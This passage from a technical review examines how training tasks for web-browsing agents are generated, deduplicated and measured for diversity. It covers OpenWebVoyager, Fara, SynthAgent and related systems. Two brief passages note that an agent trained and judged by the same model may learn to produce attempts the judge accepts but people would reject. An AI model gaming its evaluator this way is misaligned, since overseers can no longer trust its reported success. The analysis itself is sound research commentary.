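The self-instruct queries supplied only a small part of OpenWebVoyager's training data, so they may not explain its gains, even though scores rose as each cycle added new queries. The initial trajectories contained 7,253 steps, and the three cycles added 943, 1,324 and 1,333. Because each cycle reused the initial data but dropped the previous cycle's, new trajectories made up only 12% to 16% of the steps in any cycle.

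Each round of fine-tuning started from the previous model and went through the combined data two or three times, so the agent trained on GPT-4o's initial trajectories in four separate rounds. Some of the improvement could have come from this repeated training rather than from the new queries.

The agent also made wider use of a general fallback, which was to abandon a site and restart from Google Search. On WebVoyager, successful attempts that included a restart rose from 8 to 40, while those without one rose only from 120 to 126. Most of the added successes therefore included a restart, though the agent might have solved some of those tasks without one. The 460 user queries in the initial set were partly meant to teach the agent to restart in this way.

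Another problem with the measurement is that GPT-4o both selected the training trajectories and judged the tests. The agent may therefore have become better at producing attempts that GPT-4o accepts, including some that a person would reject.

To isolate the effect of the queries, the researchers would have needed a second agent with the same number of attempts and amount of training, but practising on the old queries or on new ones written by people. The closest test was a small experiment on the second cycle. Adding the first cycle's successful trajectories to the training data lowered the score on 120 WebVoyager tasks from 23.3% to 20.8%. More practice data didn't help here, though the difference is only three tasks.

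Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B by reinforcement learning on their generated tasks, varying only how many steps the agent could take per attempt. Before training, the agent solved 55.8% of 427 WebVoyager tasks. It solved 59.1% after training with a limit of 10 steps, 45.2% with a limit of 30, and 64.8% when the limit rose gradually from 10 to 30. Because the same tasks made the agent better or worse depending on the step limit, a result from a single training procedure is poor evidence about the quality of the tasks.

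### Three ways of proposing tasks for Fara-7B

More recent projects rely less on example tasks and more on information about websites. For Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues used three methods.

About 28% of the training tasks came from web pages that the researchers had selected by subject, such as films, restaurants or jobs. A model summarised what visitors to each page would probably want, then wrote and ranked several candidate tasks. It kept tasks that were clear, complete, useful to a real person and possible to check automatically, and that didn't require a login or access to paywalled content. For example, a page about the film *Wicked: For Good* on the ticket site Fandango led to a request to book two tickets at a particular New York cinema. Some tasks combined several sites or steps, such as finding a recipe and then buying the ingredients.

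About 67% of the tasks came from exploration. An agent opened a randomly chosen page, proposed a rough task and began to carry it out. After every action it revised the task to fit what it had found, so that the final version could be done on the site. Exploring gives the agent information about the site that a model working only from example tasks lacks.

The remaining 5% or so came from templates, the method closest to self-instruct. A model split a seed task into its purpose, the things it names and its conditions. It then changed these and wrote a new request, perhaps for a different product from a different shop.

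The choice of starting pages affected how many tasks became usable. The verifiers accepted 43% of attempts when exploration began from ClueWeb22, a large collection of web pages, but 16% when it began from Tranco, a ranking of popular sites. Awadallah and colleagues point out that Tranco has a higher share of corporate landing pages, which offer less to do. But 79% of the Tranco attempts ended in an error, compared with 54% for ClueWeb22, so technical problems may explain much of the difference.

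Exploration supplied roughly 101,500 training trajectories, but its tasks were usually short. By contrast, successful price comparisons averaged 32 actions, and purchases of three to seven items averaged 51. Shopping lists supplied only 1,700 trajectories. The researchers conclude that they need better ways to create complex tasks automatically.

### Choosing the mixture in advance for Fara-1.5

In the Fara-7B methods, the difficulty and style of a task largely depended on the starting page and on what the model happened to write. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues decided more of this beforehand. An initial exploration of each live site produces a summary of its content and features, which the system stores and reuses. A program then draws values for five attributes:

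- the site, from hundreds in 18 categories, with popular sites more likely
- one of six levels of complexity, from 1–5 steps up to 50–100 or more
- one of six phrasing styles, such as formal, casual, ambiguous or the clipped wording of someone typing on a phone
- one of seven types of interaction, for instance working alone, asking for a preference or waiting for confirmation
- whether the task is solvable or impossible

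These choices give 504 combinations for each site. A model receives one combination and the site summary, picks a purpose from a list of 15 and a type of user, or persona, from a list of eight to suit the site, and then writes the task. A program can draw a phrasing style at random, but a purpose drawn that way would often make no sense on the site, so it is reasonable to leave that choice to the model. A coverage tracker counts how often each value occurs so that the researchers can see which are too rare.

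The tasks then go through two filters. The first uses fixed rules to remove obvious failures, such as refusals by the model or requests that give a bare web address. In the second, a language model judges whether the task describes something real and has a clear goal. Vague requests can pass if a real person might make them. The deliberately impossible tasks presumably give the agent practice in reporting that it can't do what the user wants.

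The attributes are instructions to the model that writes the task, but the task may not match them. One sample request asks what shipping and shredding services the office-supply shop Staples offers. It has the second-highest complexity label, though it sounds like a fairly simple lookup. The tracker also can't guarantee a good mixture just by balancing each attribute separately. For instance, half the tasks could be hard and half could be casual without any being both.

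A simulated user writes some tasks only after the agent has finished another one. It looks at the conversation and the current page, then asks for something related. If the agent has just found the time of the next Boston Celtics game, the user might ask for ticket prices. Awadallah and colleagues instruct the model playing the user to make these follow-ups slightly simpler than the original task and to require some further navigation. These follow-ups are the main source of training conversations with more than one request.

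Fara-1.5 also trains on six artificial websites, where every task comes with a way to check success, which self-instruct lost on live sites. The model that writes the tasks sees a few human-written examples, browses the site and queries its database directly. For a question, it can store the correct answer or a database query that produces it. For a task that changes something, such as moving a meeting, the system compares the database before and after the attempt, and a model decides whether the right change occurred.

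### One seed query, two methods

The request for a flight from New York to London on American Airlines shows how the template and attribute methods differ. The examples below are invented.

With a template, the purpose is to find a round trip. The things it names are the airline and the two cities, and the conditions are the dates and the $800 limit. Changing these could give:

> Find a round trip on Delta from Chicago to Paris, leaving on 3 March and returning on 10 March, for under $900.

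This is a reasonable new task, and changing the airline means the agent has to use a different website. Changing only the cities and dates would have produced a near-duplicate. Swapping values can also make a task impossible. For example, replacing American Airlines with Ryanair in the original request wouldn't work, because Ryanair doesn't fly across the Atlantic. A model might know this, but nothing in the template prevents the swap.

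The attribute method needs no seed query. It can start from the American Airlines site and produce quite different requests:

| Complexity | Phrasing | Interaction | Solvable? | Possible request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Phone fragment | Works alone | Yes | "carry on size london flight" |
| Level 3 | Casual | Asks for a preference | Yes | "need to get from New York to London before Christmas, ask me which times work" |
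| Level 4 | Formal | Waits for confirmation | Yes | "Select the cheapest nonstop round trip to London for 15–22 December and obtain my approval before paying." |
| Level 3 | Fully specified | Works alone | No | "Find a flight from New York to London on 30 February for under $800." |

All four requests are about flights to London on one site, but they require the agent to do different things: read a baggage policy, ask a question, stop before payment, and notice an impossible date. The template method would produce this range only if the seed tasks already contained it.

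The attribute method has a similar limitation, because it varies only what the researchers thought to list. No attribute specifies which physical actions a task should require, so the tracker wouldn't reveal a shortage of dragging tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that dragging was the weakest skill in every agent they tested. Awadallah and colleagues added dragging examples separately, and these made up 0.8% of the training data.

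## How are novelty and duplication measured?

Most generators discard a new task if it is too similar to an earlier one, but they measure similarity in different ways. The original self-instruct loop compares wording, Patel and colleagues compare the meaning of sentences, and the coverage tracker for Fara-1.5 counts attributes. Two tasks can be near-duplicates by one of these measures and quite different by another.

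### Shared wording

ROUGE-L, the measure in the original self-instruct filter, counts the words in the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts. These shared words must be in the same order but needn't be next to each other. For texts $x$ and $y$ with $|x|$ and $|y|$ words, the usual formula is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(x,y) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(x,y)}{|x|+|y|}$$

Some invented flight requests show how the 0.7 cut-off that Wang and colleagues chose works in practice. Suppose the pool already contains this one, which has 21 words:

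> Find a round trip from New York to London leaving on 15 December and returning on 22 December for under $800

| New request | LCS | ROUGE-L | Decision at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same, but from Los Angeles to Paris | 18 | 0.86 | Reject |
| The same, but from Los Angeles to Paris, 3 to 10 March, under $900 | 13 | 0.62 | Accept |
| "I need return flights to London from New York, 15 to 22 December, costing less than $800" | 7 | 0.37 | Accept |

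The second request keeps the original sentence and changes only the values. The filter catches it if only the cities change, but lets it through if the dates and price change too, even though the agent would fill in the same form in the same way. The reworded request passes easily, although it asks for exactly the same flights.

The filter also rejects tasks that aren't duplicates. "Find the return date of my flight from New York to London" and "Change the return date of my flight from New York to London" share 11 of their 12 words, so they score 0.92. The filter would reject whichever came second, even though finding the date only requires reading a page and changing it alters a booking. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 would catch the request with new dates and a new price, but it would also reject more tasks that differ in one important word.

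### Shared meaning

Sentence embeddings are meant to deal with rewording. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The cosine similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embedding vectors point in the same direction. A flight request and a reworded version of it would probably score high, as they should. But a request to find a return date and a request to change it would probably score high too, because embeddings mostly reflect subject matter.

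The scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from the same collection of chat data for two sets of experiments. The average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) was 0.634 with LLaMA and 0.230 with Qwen. The strictness of a 0.7 similarity cut-off therefore depends on the embedding model. Patel and colleagues used almost the same cut-off for sentence similarity as Wang and colleagues did for ROUGE-L, but the two filters aren't equally strict.

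A language model can also read the tasks and rate them. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) had a model score each instruction from 1 to 10 for diversity, relevance, conciseness and correctness, and required an overall score of at least 8. Since the overall score is an average, an instruction with 5 for diversity and 9 for everything else would pass. The diversity rating has no formula behind it, and its value depends on how much of the set the model sees. A model that sees one task at a time can't account for forty similar tasks already in the pool. Sordo and colleagues also later remove items whose embeddings are too close.

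*MetaSynth* (Riaz, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2025) is a system for writing varied documents. A model compares each new document with summaries of the earlier ones and suggests changes if it is too similar. This comparison could detect that two flight searches need the same clicks, but it takes more computation as the set grows.

### Shared actions

What matters most for an agent is whether two tasks require similar actions. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, measure this by comparing sequences of tool calls. They designed their measures for data that tests agents, but the same calculations work for training tasks. For sequences $F_i$ and $F_j$ of lengths $q_i$ and $q_j$, the similarity is

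$$K_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(F_i,F_j)}{\max(q_i,q_j)}$$

where Lev, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose that finding the return date takes three actions: open the list of trips, open the booking, give the answer. Changing it takes five: open the list of trips, open the booking, open the date form, choose a date, confirm. One replacement and two insertions turn the shorter sequence into the longer one, so the similarity is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4, compared with 0.92 for the wording. The flight searches with different cities would score 1, provided that the comparison ignores what the agent types.

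Comparing trajectories corrects the worst errors of ROUGE-L, but it can't screen tasks before an agent has attempted them. It can also make two identical tasks look different, because an agent may reach the same result by different routes.

Counting sites, tools or kinds of goal is simpler. A plain count can mislead, though. If 91 of 100 tasks are for one site and nine other sites have one task each, the set covers ten sites but gives hardly any practice on nine of them. Entropy takes the balance into account:

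$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of tasks in category $i$. If $H$ is computed with natural logarithms, $e^H$ is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. That number is about 1.6 in this example, and it would be 10 if each site had ten tasks. Wang, Maddi and colleagues apply entropy to combinations of attributes, such as a city and a type of tourist attraction. The result is easy to interpret, but it misses any difference that the chosen categories leave out.

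Wang and colleagues counted pairs of a main verb and its object, such as "find" and "flight", in the original self-instruct data. They extracted a pair from 26,559 of the 52,445 instructions. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for 14% of all instructions, so no small group of patterns dominated the set. These counts would distinguish finding a date from changing one, but they would treat a search for a cheap flight the same as a search for a flight with a wheelchair space.

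### Finding duplicates and describing spread

Researchers combine these comparisons to describe a whole set of tasks. To find duplicates, they look at each task's nearest neighbour, the task most similar to it. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2024), in *Better Synthetic Data by Retrieving and Transforming Existing Datasets*, count an example $s$ in data set $D$ as unique if

$$\max_{s' \in D,\; s' \neq s} \text{ROUGE-L}(s,s') < T$$

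for a chosen threshold $T$. When a model wrote training examples for five narrow tasks, such as elementary mathematics questions, more than half of the examples were near-duplicates in three of the five.

Average pairwise similarity describes how spread out a set is. For $N$ tasks it is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i,x_j)$$

and $1-\bar{s}$ serves as a diversity score. This is a poor way to find duplicates. Take 100 queries made up of ten copies each of ten unrelated queries. There are 4,950 pairs, and only 450 of them match. The average similarity is 450/4,950, or 0.09, so the set scores 0.91 for diversity although 90 of the queries are redundant. A set of 100 different flight queries, each with a similarity of 0.4 to every other, would score only 0.6 despite having no duplicates.

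The same thing happens with real data. Yang and colleagues built a set of 10,000 training examples that contained only 100 distinct ones. The average cosine distance between pairs of examples was 0.634, the same as for a random selection without deliberate copying. The copies hardly change the average because, if each example appears equally often, only 1% of pairs are identical. But the model trained on the copies did far worse than the one trained on the random selection, scoring −1.35 against 1.20 on a scale that combines two tests of chat ability.

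Average distance and nearest-neighbour distance can disagree even without copying. Riaz and colleagues compared biomedical documents generated from a fixed prompt with documents that *MetaSynth* generated starting from keywords. The average distance between documents was almost the same (0.230 and 0.228), so the *MetaSynth* documents were no more spread out overall. But the distance to the nearest neighbour was 35% higher, at 0.143 instead of 0.106, because fewer of them were close to another document.

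The Vendi score, which Wang, Maddi and colleagues also use, handles copies better. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $m$ tasks and calculates

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/m$. In the example of ten copies of ten queries, ten eigenvalues equal 0.1 and the rest are zero, so the score is exactly 10, the number of different queries. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the Vendi score of the copied set was about one thirtieth of the random selection's. But it still inherits the faults of whatever similarity measure fills the table. With ROUGE-L, a reworded copy would count as mostly new.

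### The WebVoyager check

He and colleagues used embeddings to check for repetition among the 643 WebVoyager test tasks. Of the 206,403 task pairs, 49 had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and 140 were between 0.7 and 0.8, while 99.68% were below 0.6. They looked at all 189 pairs above 0.7 and found them acceptable.

That manual check is good evidence that the set contains few outright repeats, but the 99.68% is much weaker evidence of variety. The tasks are spread over 15 sites, so about 93% of the pairs compare tasks for different sites, such as a recipe search and a flight search. Nearly all of those pairs would be dissimilar even if each site's tasks were repetitive. About 660 pairs scored 0.6 or more. If all of them were same-site pairs, they would make up about 5% of the roughly 13,500 such pairs, which is still low but well above 0.32%.

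Pair counts also don't show how many tasks have a close neighbour. The 189 pairs above 0.7 could involve as few as 20 tasks or as many as 378. Counting the tasks whose nearest neighbour was above 0.7 would have given the number. The comparison used only the text of the requests, so it doesn't show how many different sequences of actions the tasks require.

### Scores for large sets of text

Self-BLEU is an average of pairwise scores based on BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU looks for shared runs of consecutive words:

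$$\mathrm{BLEU}(x,y) = b\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(D) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{x \neq y} \mathrm{BLEU}(x,y)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in $x$ that also occur in $y$, and $b$ lowers the score if $x$ is shorter than $y$. A lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording. Changing the cities in the flight request gives a BLEU score of 0.72. Changing the dates and price as well lowers it to 0.28, far below the ROUGE-L score of 0.62, because each new value breaks several matching runs. Swapping values in a template can therefore easily produce a low Self-BLEU even though the tasks are nearly the same. Some studies compare each text with all the others at once instead of in pairs, so their scores may not be comparable with pairwise scores.

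The compression ratio avoids comparing pairs at all. A program joins the texts together and compresses them with an ordinary tool such as gzip:

$$\mathrm{CR}(D) = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

Repetitive text compresses well, so a high compression ratio means low diversity. The ratio doesn't detect rewording, and gzip can only refer back to the previous 32 kilobytes, or roughly 300 short instructions. It can therefore miss copies that are further apart, and shuffling the file may change the score. A variant replaces each word with its part of speech before compressing. This would expose the flight template, because changing the cities and dates leaves the grammar the same.

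*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) used the compression ratio to compare five sets of training instructions. Since longer texts tend to look more repetitive, it also compared the sets after cutting them to the same size and the instructions to the same length.

| Data set | Written by | Ratio, full data | Ratio, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | People | 2.89 | 2.37 |
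| Super-NaturalInstructions | People | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Dolly | People | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Alpaca | Mostly a model | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| Unnatural Instructions | Mostly a model | 4.19 | 6.04 |

The human-written sets were more varied than the model-written ones in both comparisons, but the order among the human-written sets changed. Dolly fell from first to third, and Open Assistant rose from third to first. Dolly has the best ratio for the full data but covers only eight kinds of task, so varied wording is a poor sign of varied tasks.

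The study left out Self-BLEU and the average similarity scores because their estimated computing times ranged from 48 to 800 hours. Fifty thousand instructions form about 1.25 billion pairs. The compression ratio was much faster to compute, and on news summaries it correlated strongly with most of the other word-based measures, but not with Self-BLEU. The study therefore recommends reporting both the compression ratio and Self-BLEU where possible, along with the length of the texts and how often long phrases recur.

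Different measures can also rank the same sets differently. *SELF-FOVEATE* (Li, Lu and Zhao, 2025) compared four sets of generated questions with the real test questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering data set. The real questions ranked first of the five for diversity by Self-BLEU, which compares wording, but fourth by a measure based on embeddings. A claim that one task set is "more diverse" than another therefore means little without the name of the measure.

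Changes that damage the data can also raise its diversity score. Wang, Maddi and colleagues started with conversations about tourist attractions in which some types of attraction were rare. Replacing the type of attraction in existing requests raised the combined diversity score from 0.48 to 0.65. But the share of valid examples fell from 100% to 82%, partly because a request for sporting attractions could now lead to a question about museums or concerts. Having GPT-4o-mini write new examples gave a diversity score of 0.70, with 99% valid. Swapping products between shops could make generated web tasks invalid in the same way.

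### New compared with what?

The novelty of a task $x$ depends on the set $R$ that it is compared with:

$$\mathrm{novelty}(x,R) = 1 - \max_{r \in R}\,\mathrm{sim}(x,r)$$

Comparing generated tasks with the seeds shows whether the model has produced tasks that differ from its examples. Wang and colleagues calculated each generated instruction's highest ROUGE-L score against the 175 seeds and found many with little overlap. The filter guaranteed part of this result, because it had already removed any instruction that scored 0.7 or more against a pool that included the seeds. Tasks can also differ from every seed and still repeat one another.

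The filter compares each new task with those already in the pool, so the order in which tasks arrive affects which ones are kept. If a vague request enters first, it can block a clearer version of the same task. The filter also doesn't limit how many moderately similar tasks enter. A thousand flight requests could all pass if no two reached a similarity of 0.7.

Comparing training tasks with the test set checks for leakage, meaning test material in the training data. An agent that has practised a test task may remember the route through a website, or even the answer, so its score no longer measures how well it handles new tasks.

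Wang and colleagues checked their seeds against both of their test sets. The highest ROUGE-L scores averaged 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions and 0.34 for the 252 everyday tasks. One seed, "answer the following question", also appeared word for word in the everyday set, though the questions that followed were different. These low averages suggest little copying, but they are weaker evidence against rewording. The reworded flight request scored 0.37, close to the average for the everyday tasks, so ROUGE-L couldn't have distinguished it from an ordinary new task. The check also covered only the seeds, not the 52,445 instructions GPT-3 then wrote, any of which could have been more similar to a test task.

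For web agents, test requests, templates or sites can leak into training. In *OpenWebVoyager*, all 15 sites in the WebVoyager test also appeared in training. Practising on these sites is legitimate, but the result then measures performance on familiar sites. The greater risk is that a practice query matches a test task. The researchers asked for new queries that were "similar but not duplicated" relative to existing ones, which discourages duplicates within the pool but doesn't by itself keep test tasks out. Some overlap would not be surprising, because self-instruct produced both these queries and many of the WebVoyager tasks, for the same popular sites.

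A direct check would compare every query with every test task for the same site. Over the whole project, self-instruct produced about 50 queries for each of the 15 sites, and the test has about 43 tasks per site, so this would take only about 32,000 comparisons. People could then read the closest matches, as He and colleagues did for repeats within the test.

### Do the scores predict training results?

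Yang and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison. They used various selection methods to build 53 sets of 10,000 chat examples each, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each set, and compared each set's diversity with the trained model's results on two chat tests. They repeated the experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B and 25 sets. The table gives the correlations for some of the diversity measures, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

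| Measure | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Coverage of the source data | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Average cosine distance | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Distance to nearest neighbour | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Varied vocabulary didn't predict better results. Most of the embedding measures did, but less reliably for Qwen. NovelSum, which Yang and colleagues designed after studying where the other measures failed, did best. It adds up a novelty value for every example:

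$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_i(j)}\,\sqrt{\sigma(x_j)}\;d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, and neighbours are ranked from the nearest, at rank 1, so the closest count most. The density $\sigma$ is higher where the source data has many examples close together. This gives more credit for differences within crowded subjects such as mathematics and code, where a model can still learn different things from similar-looking examples.

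The 0.97 correlation for LLaMA is probably somewhat inflated. Doubling the exponent on the rank weight lowered it to 0.81, and doubling the density exponent lowered it to 0.76, so the result depends on settings that suit these data sets. The Qwen result is a better test, and so is an experiment in which Yang and colleagues used NovelSum to choose the training data. The resulting LLaMA model scored 1.55 on their combined scale, against 1.32 for the best other selection method.

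Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, measure diversity against a reference set instead. With sets of equal size, their score is

$$\mathcal{D} = \exp\left(-\frac{W - W_{\text{near}}}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $W_{\text{near}}$ is the average distance from each generated text to the nearest reference text. $W$ is the average distance when each generated text has to be paired with a different reference text, in the best possible arrangement, and $\kappa$ is the typical distance between reference texts. If every generated problem imitates the same reference problem, $W_{\text{near}}$ is small but $W$ is large, so the score is low.

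In one study, GPT-4.1 rewrote school mathematics problems to produce seven training sets, using between 0.1% and 10% of the original problems as seeds. Across the seven sets, the diversity score correlated at 0.973 with the accuracy of a small Llama model trained on them. However, the sets differed mainly in the number of seeds, so any score that rose steadily with that number would have correlated well with accuracy, and the number itself might have too.

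The relationship was weaker in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), which varied how a model generated examples for training detectors of behaviours such as sycophancy. Across 112 configurations, ratings of how successfully the examples showed the behaviour predicted the detectors' performance poorly. Adding a diversity measure, such as inverse compression ratio, to ratings of success and coherence made the prediction more consistent, but no correlation exceeded 0.49.

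These experiments used chat, mathematics and text classification, where every example in the set goes into training. In agent training, all attempts at a task may fail, leaving nothing to imitate. The diversity score for the proposed tasks can therefore differ considerably from the score for the trajectories kept for training, especially if unusual tasks fail most often.

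## Does exploring a website first produce better tasks?

Tasks written after exploring a website usually train better agents than tasks written from memory, but a brief look at the site may not be enough. The best results come from methods that explore much of the site and correct tasks that turn out to be impossible.

### Writing tasks from memory

Language models favor likely text, so when asked for tasks on a shopping site, they tend to produce ones that suit almost any shop, such as finding a product or sorting results by price. Example tasks in the prompt push the new ones further towards the same requests. In *SynthAgent*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used several methods to generate tasks for WebArena's sites and plotted the tasks' embeddings. The self-instruct tasks clustered in one small area, while those from their own method, SynthAgent, were spread out much like human-written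 tasks.

A model also can't recall a particular site's details from memory, so it has to guess them when it writes tasks this way. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) measured how often an agent could complete such tasks. They had a model write 5,000 tasks for Android apps using only written descriptions and opening screens. An agent built on GPT-4o completed 21.3% of them. When the model wrote tasks from records of exploring the apps, the same agent completed 46.0%. The difference was particularly clear for tasks that involve deleting, editing or looking up stored data, probably because a description of a calendar app, for example, doesn't list the appointments in it.

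Tasks written from memory can be much more reliable than this. *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues, 2025) introduced InSTA, a system that generates tasks for a very large number of websites. In its first version, the model saw only a site's address and some example tasks for other sites. Human workers who tried the tasks for 100 sites reported completing 89% of those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, 85% of those by GPT-4o and 75% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, but only 54% of those by human annotators. On less popular sites, about 40% of the human-written tasks were feasible, against over 80% of the model-written ones, while on popular sites the rates were about equal. Trabucco and colleagues attribute the difference to the annotators' unfamiliarity with obscure sites.

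This is a good reason to let models write tasks for obscure sites, but it isn't evidence for exploring first, because the models never saw the pages. They probably did well because their tasks were generic. When Llama wrote tasks for 150,000 sites, the most common kinds included news searches, recipe searches and product lookups, which most sites of the right type support. Asking for common things can keep a model's tasks feasible, but it also makes them less varied.

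### From one click to a whole site

In grounded generation, a model writes tasks from what an agent or program has observed. For agents that call tools, the model starts from results the tools have returned. For websites and apps, the methods differ mainly in how much of the site or app they cover and when the model writes the task.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OS-Genesis*, begin with actions and work back to tasks. A program clicks, types and scrolls its way through an app or website without a goal, saving the screen before and after each action. GPT-4o looks at one such change and describes the action, for example opening a dropdown menu. It then infers a larger goal that could include the action, such as configuring the app's settings. GPT-4o attempts the resulting task, and a separate prompt grades the attempt from 1 to 5. Training selects a trajectory with grade $R_i$ with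 probability

$$P_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k}$$

so good attempts appear more often, but incomplete ones can still contribute.

An action observed while exploring a website is certainly possible, but the larger task a model infers from it may not be. For example, if a click on an airline's site opens a form for paying with miles, a model might infer a task to book a flight with 30,000 miles without having seen whether the account has any.

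*Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reduces this guesswork by changing the task as the agent acts. GPT-4o starts from a site's homepage with a vague task and takes a first step. After each further action, it rewrites the task to fit what it has found. In one example, a request to find today's deals on Amazon becomes a request to go to the checkout with a particular discounted Wi-Fi router. At the end, one model summarises the trajectory as a task, and another checks that the trajectory completes it. Microsoft's exploration method for Fara-7B works in much the same way. The final task should be feasible because the agent has already carried it out, but some early actions may be irrelevant to it.

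Like OS-Genesis, SynthAgent infers tasks from single changes, but it explores more evenly. A language model sorts the buttons, links and fields on a page into groups by function, such as search or account management. The program then tries at most two unvisited elements from each group, so a long list of product links can't dominate the exploration. Pages had an average of 46 interactive elements in six groups.

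An agent then attempts each task, and the model changes the task only if there is a conflict:

$$\text{repair} = \neg\,\text{ExistsUI} \;\lor\; \text{MissingArgs} \;\lor\; \text{Stall}$$

The model repairs a task that lacks a necessary detail or mentions something that isn't on the site. It also repairs the task if the agent stops making progress, for instance when three actions in a row change nothing. The new version has to fit what the agent has seen and stay close to the original. One task was to find the cheapest product in a search for vitamin supplements. The site didn't open the intended subcategory, so the model changed the task to finding the cheapest product in the health and household category. After a repair, the recorded trajectory can still contain actions that served the old goal, so a model later removes or reorders steps.

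A later version of InSTA adds a feedback step: an agent tries a first task, and the proposer uses the result to write another. Ramrakhya and colleagues point out that InSTA goes through this cycle only once. Their own system, AutoPlay, explores each app in several long sessions. After each session, a model summarises what the agent saw, and the agent uses the summaries to look for something new in the next one. Another model then writes tasks from the record of one session and a guideline for a type of task, such as creating, editing or deleting items. One session can supply many tasks that use real names and dates from the app.

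*AutoSurfer* (Faisal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explores a website more systematically. The program keeps a queue of pages and works outwards from the homepage. It opens menus to find the options inside and skips functions it has already found elsewhere. On each page, it tries to cover all the suitable fixed controls but only samples changing content. For example, it might open only two forums from a long list because their pages work alike. It also saves the actions that led to each page, so a model can combine several steps into a task such as creating a new forum. An agent then attempts the task with the saved actions as a hint.

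### Comparing the methods on the same sites

Wang, Liang and colleagues compared SynthAgent with self-instruct, OS-Genesis and Explorer under similar conditions. For each method, GPT-4.1 wrote and attempted up to 500 tasks on each of five WebArena sites. The researchers then fine-tuned small agents on the resulting data. They tested the agents on 226 other tasks for the same sites and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites that had supplied no training tasks.

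| Training data | WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | WebArena, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Online-Mind2Web, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.80% | 8.85% | 14.29% |
| Self-instruct | 11.50% | 13.33% | 16.78% |
| OS-Genesis | 13.27% | 14.60% | 16.62% |
| Explorer | 4.44% | 4.96% | 8.44% |
| SynthAgent | 20.80% | 17.26% | 23.56% |

With Qwen, OS-Genesis, which creates tasks after seeing the results of single actions, beat self-instruct by only four tasks on the familiar sites of WebArena, and the two were practically equal on the new sites of Online-Mind2Web. This weakens the general case for grounding tasks in exploration.

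OS-Genesis did much better in its original tests. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B for AndroidWorld, a test of Android apps, it scored 17.41% with OS-Genesis and 9.82% with self-instruct. GPT-4o saw the opening screens in their self-instruct baseline, so it wasn't working entirely from memory either. The method may work differently on apps and websites. But Wang, Liang and colleagues also say they adapted the generation part of the OS-Genesis code, so their version may have lacked the graded sampling of trajectories.

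SynthAgent had a much larger lead over self-instruct, solving 21 more WebArena tasks with Qwen. With only 20 tasks per site, it reached about 10.6%, close to what self-instruct achieved with up to 500.

SynthAgent's advantage on new sites is less certain. The Online-Mind2Web scores in the table are averages from three judges. SynthAgent led self-instruct by 14.0 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the judge, but by 2.7 with GPT-5.1 and 3.7 with the judge that Xue and colleagues designed. GPT-4.1 also produced the training trajectories, so it may give higher scores to an agent that has learned to imitate it.

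### Variety without feasibility

Wang, Liang and colleagues also removed parts of SynthAgent to see what each contributed. These are the WebArena results with Qwen:

| Version | Success rate | Tasks solved, of 226 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete SynthAgent | 20.80% | 47 |
| Without grouping elements by function | 17.26% | 39 |
| Without editing trajectories | 16.81% | 38 |
| Without repairing tasks | 15.93% | 36 |
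| Without repairing or editing | 15.93% | 36 |

Without task repair, the agent solved 11 fewer test tasks than with the full system, even though GPT-5.1 rated the tasks slightly more diverse, at 84 against 82. That small difference in diversity isn't reliable, because the average rating from three models was lower without repair (85) than with it (88). Variety did not make up for infeasible tasks. Without repair, GPT-4.1 judged only 47.4% of the attempts complete, compared with 96.5% in the full system.

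The 96.5% is also too high as a measure of how many tasks the agent completed on the websites. The figure was 73.8% with repair but no editing. Editing happens without returning to the site, so it can clean up the record of an attempt but can't complete anything the agent left undone.

Exploration alone explains about half of SynthAgent's advantage over self-instruct. The version without repair or editing solved 36 tasks, against 26 for self-instruct, and the other parts together added 11. Editing gave no benefit without repair, perhaps because much of what it removes is left over from changes to the task. However, the effects of the individual parts differ by only a few test tasks, so the experiment doesn't reliably show which one matters most.

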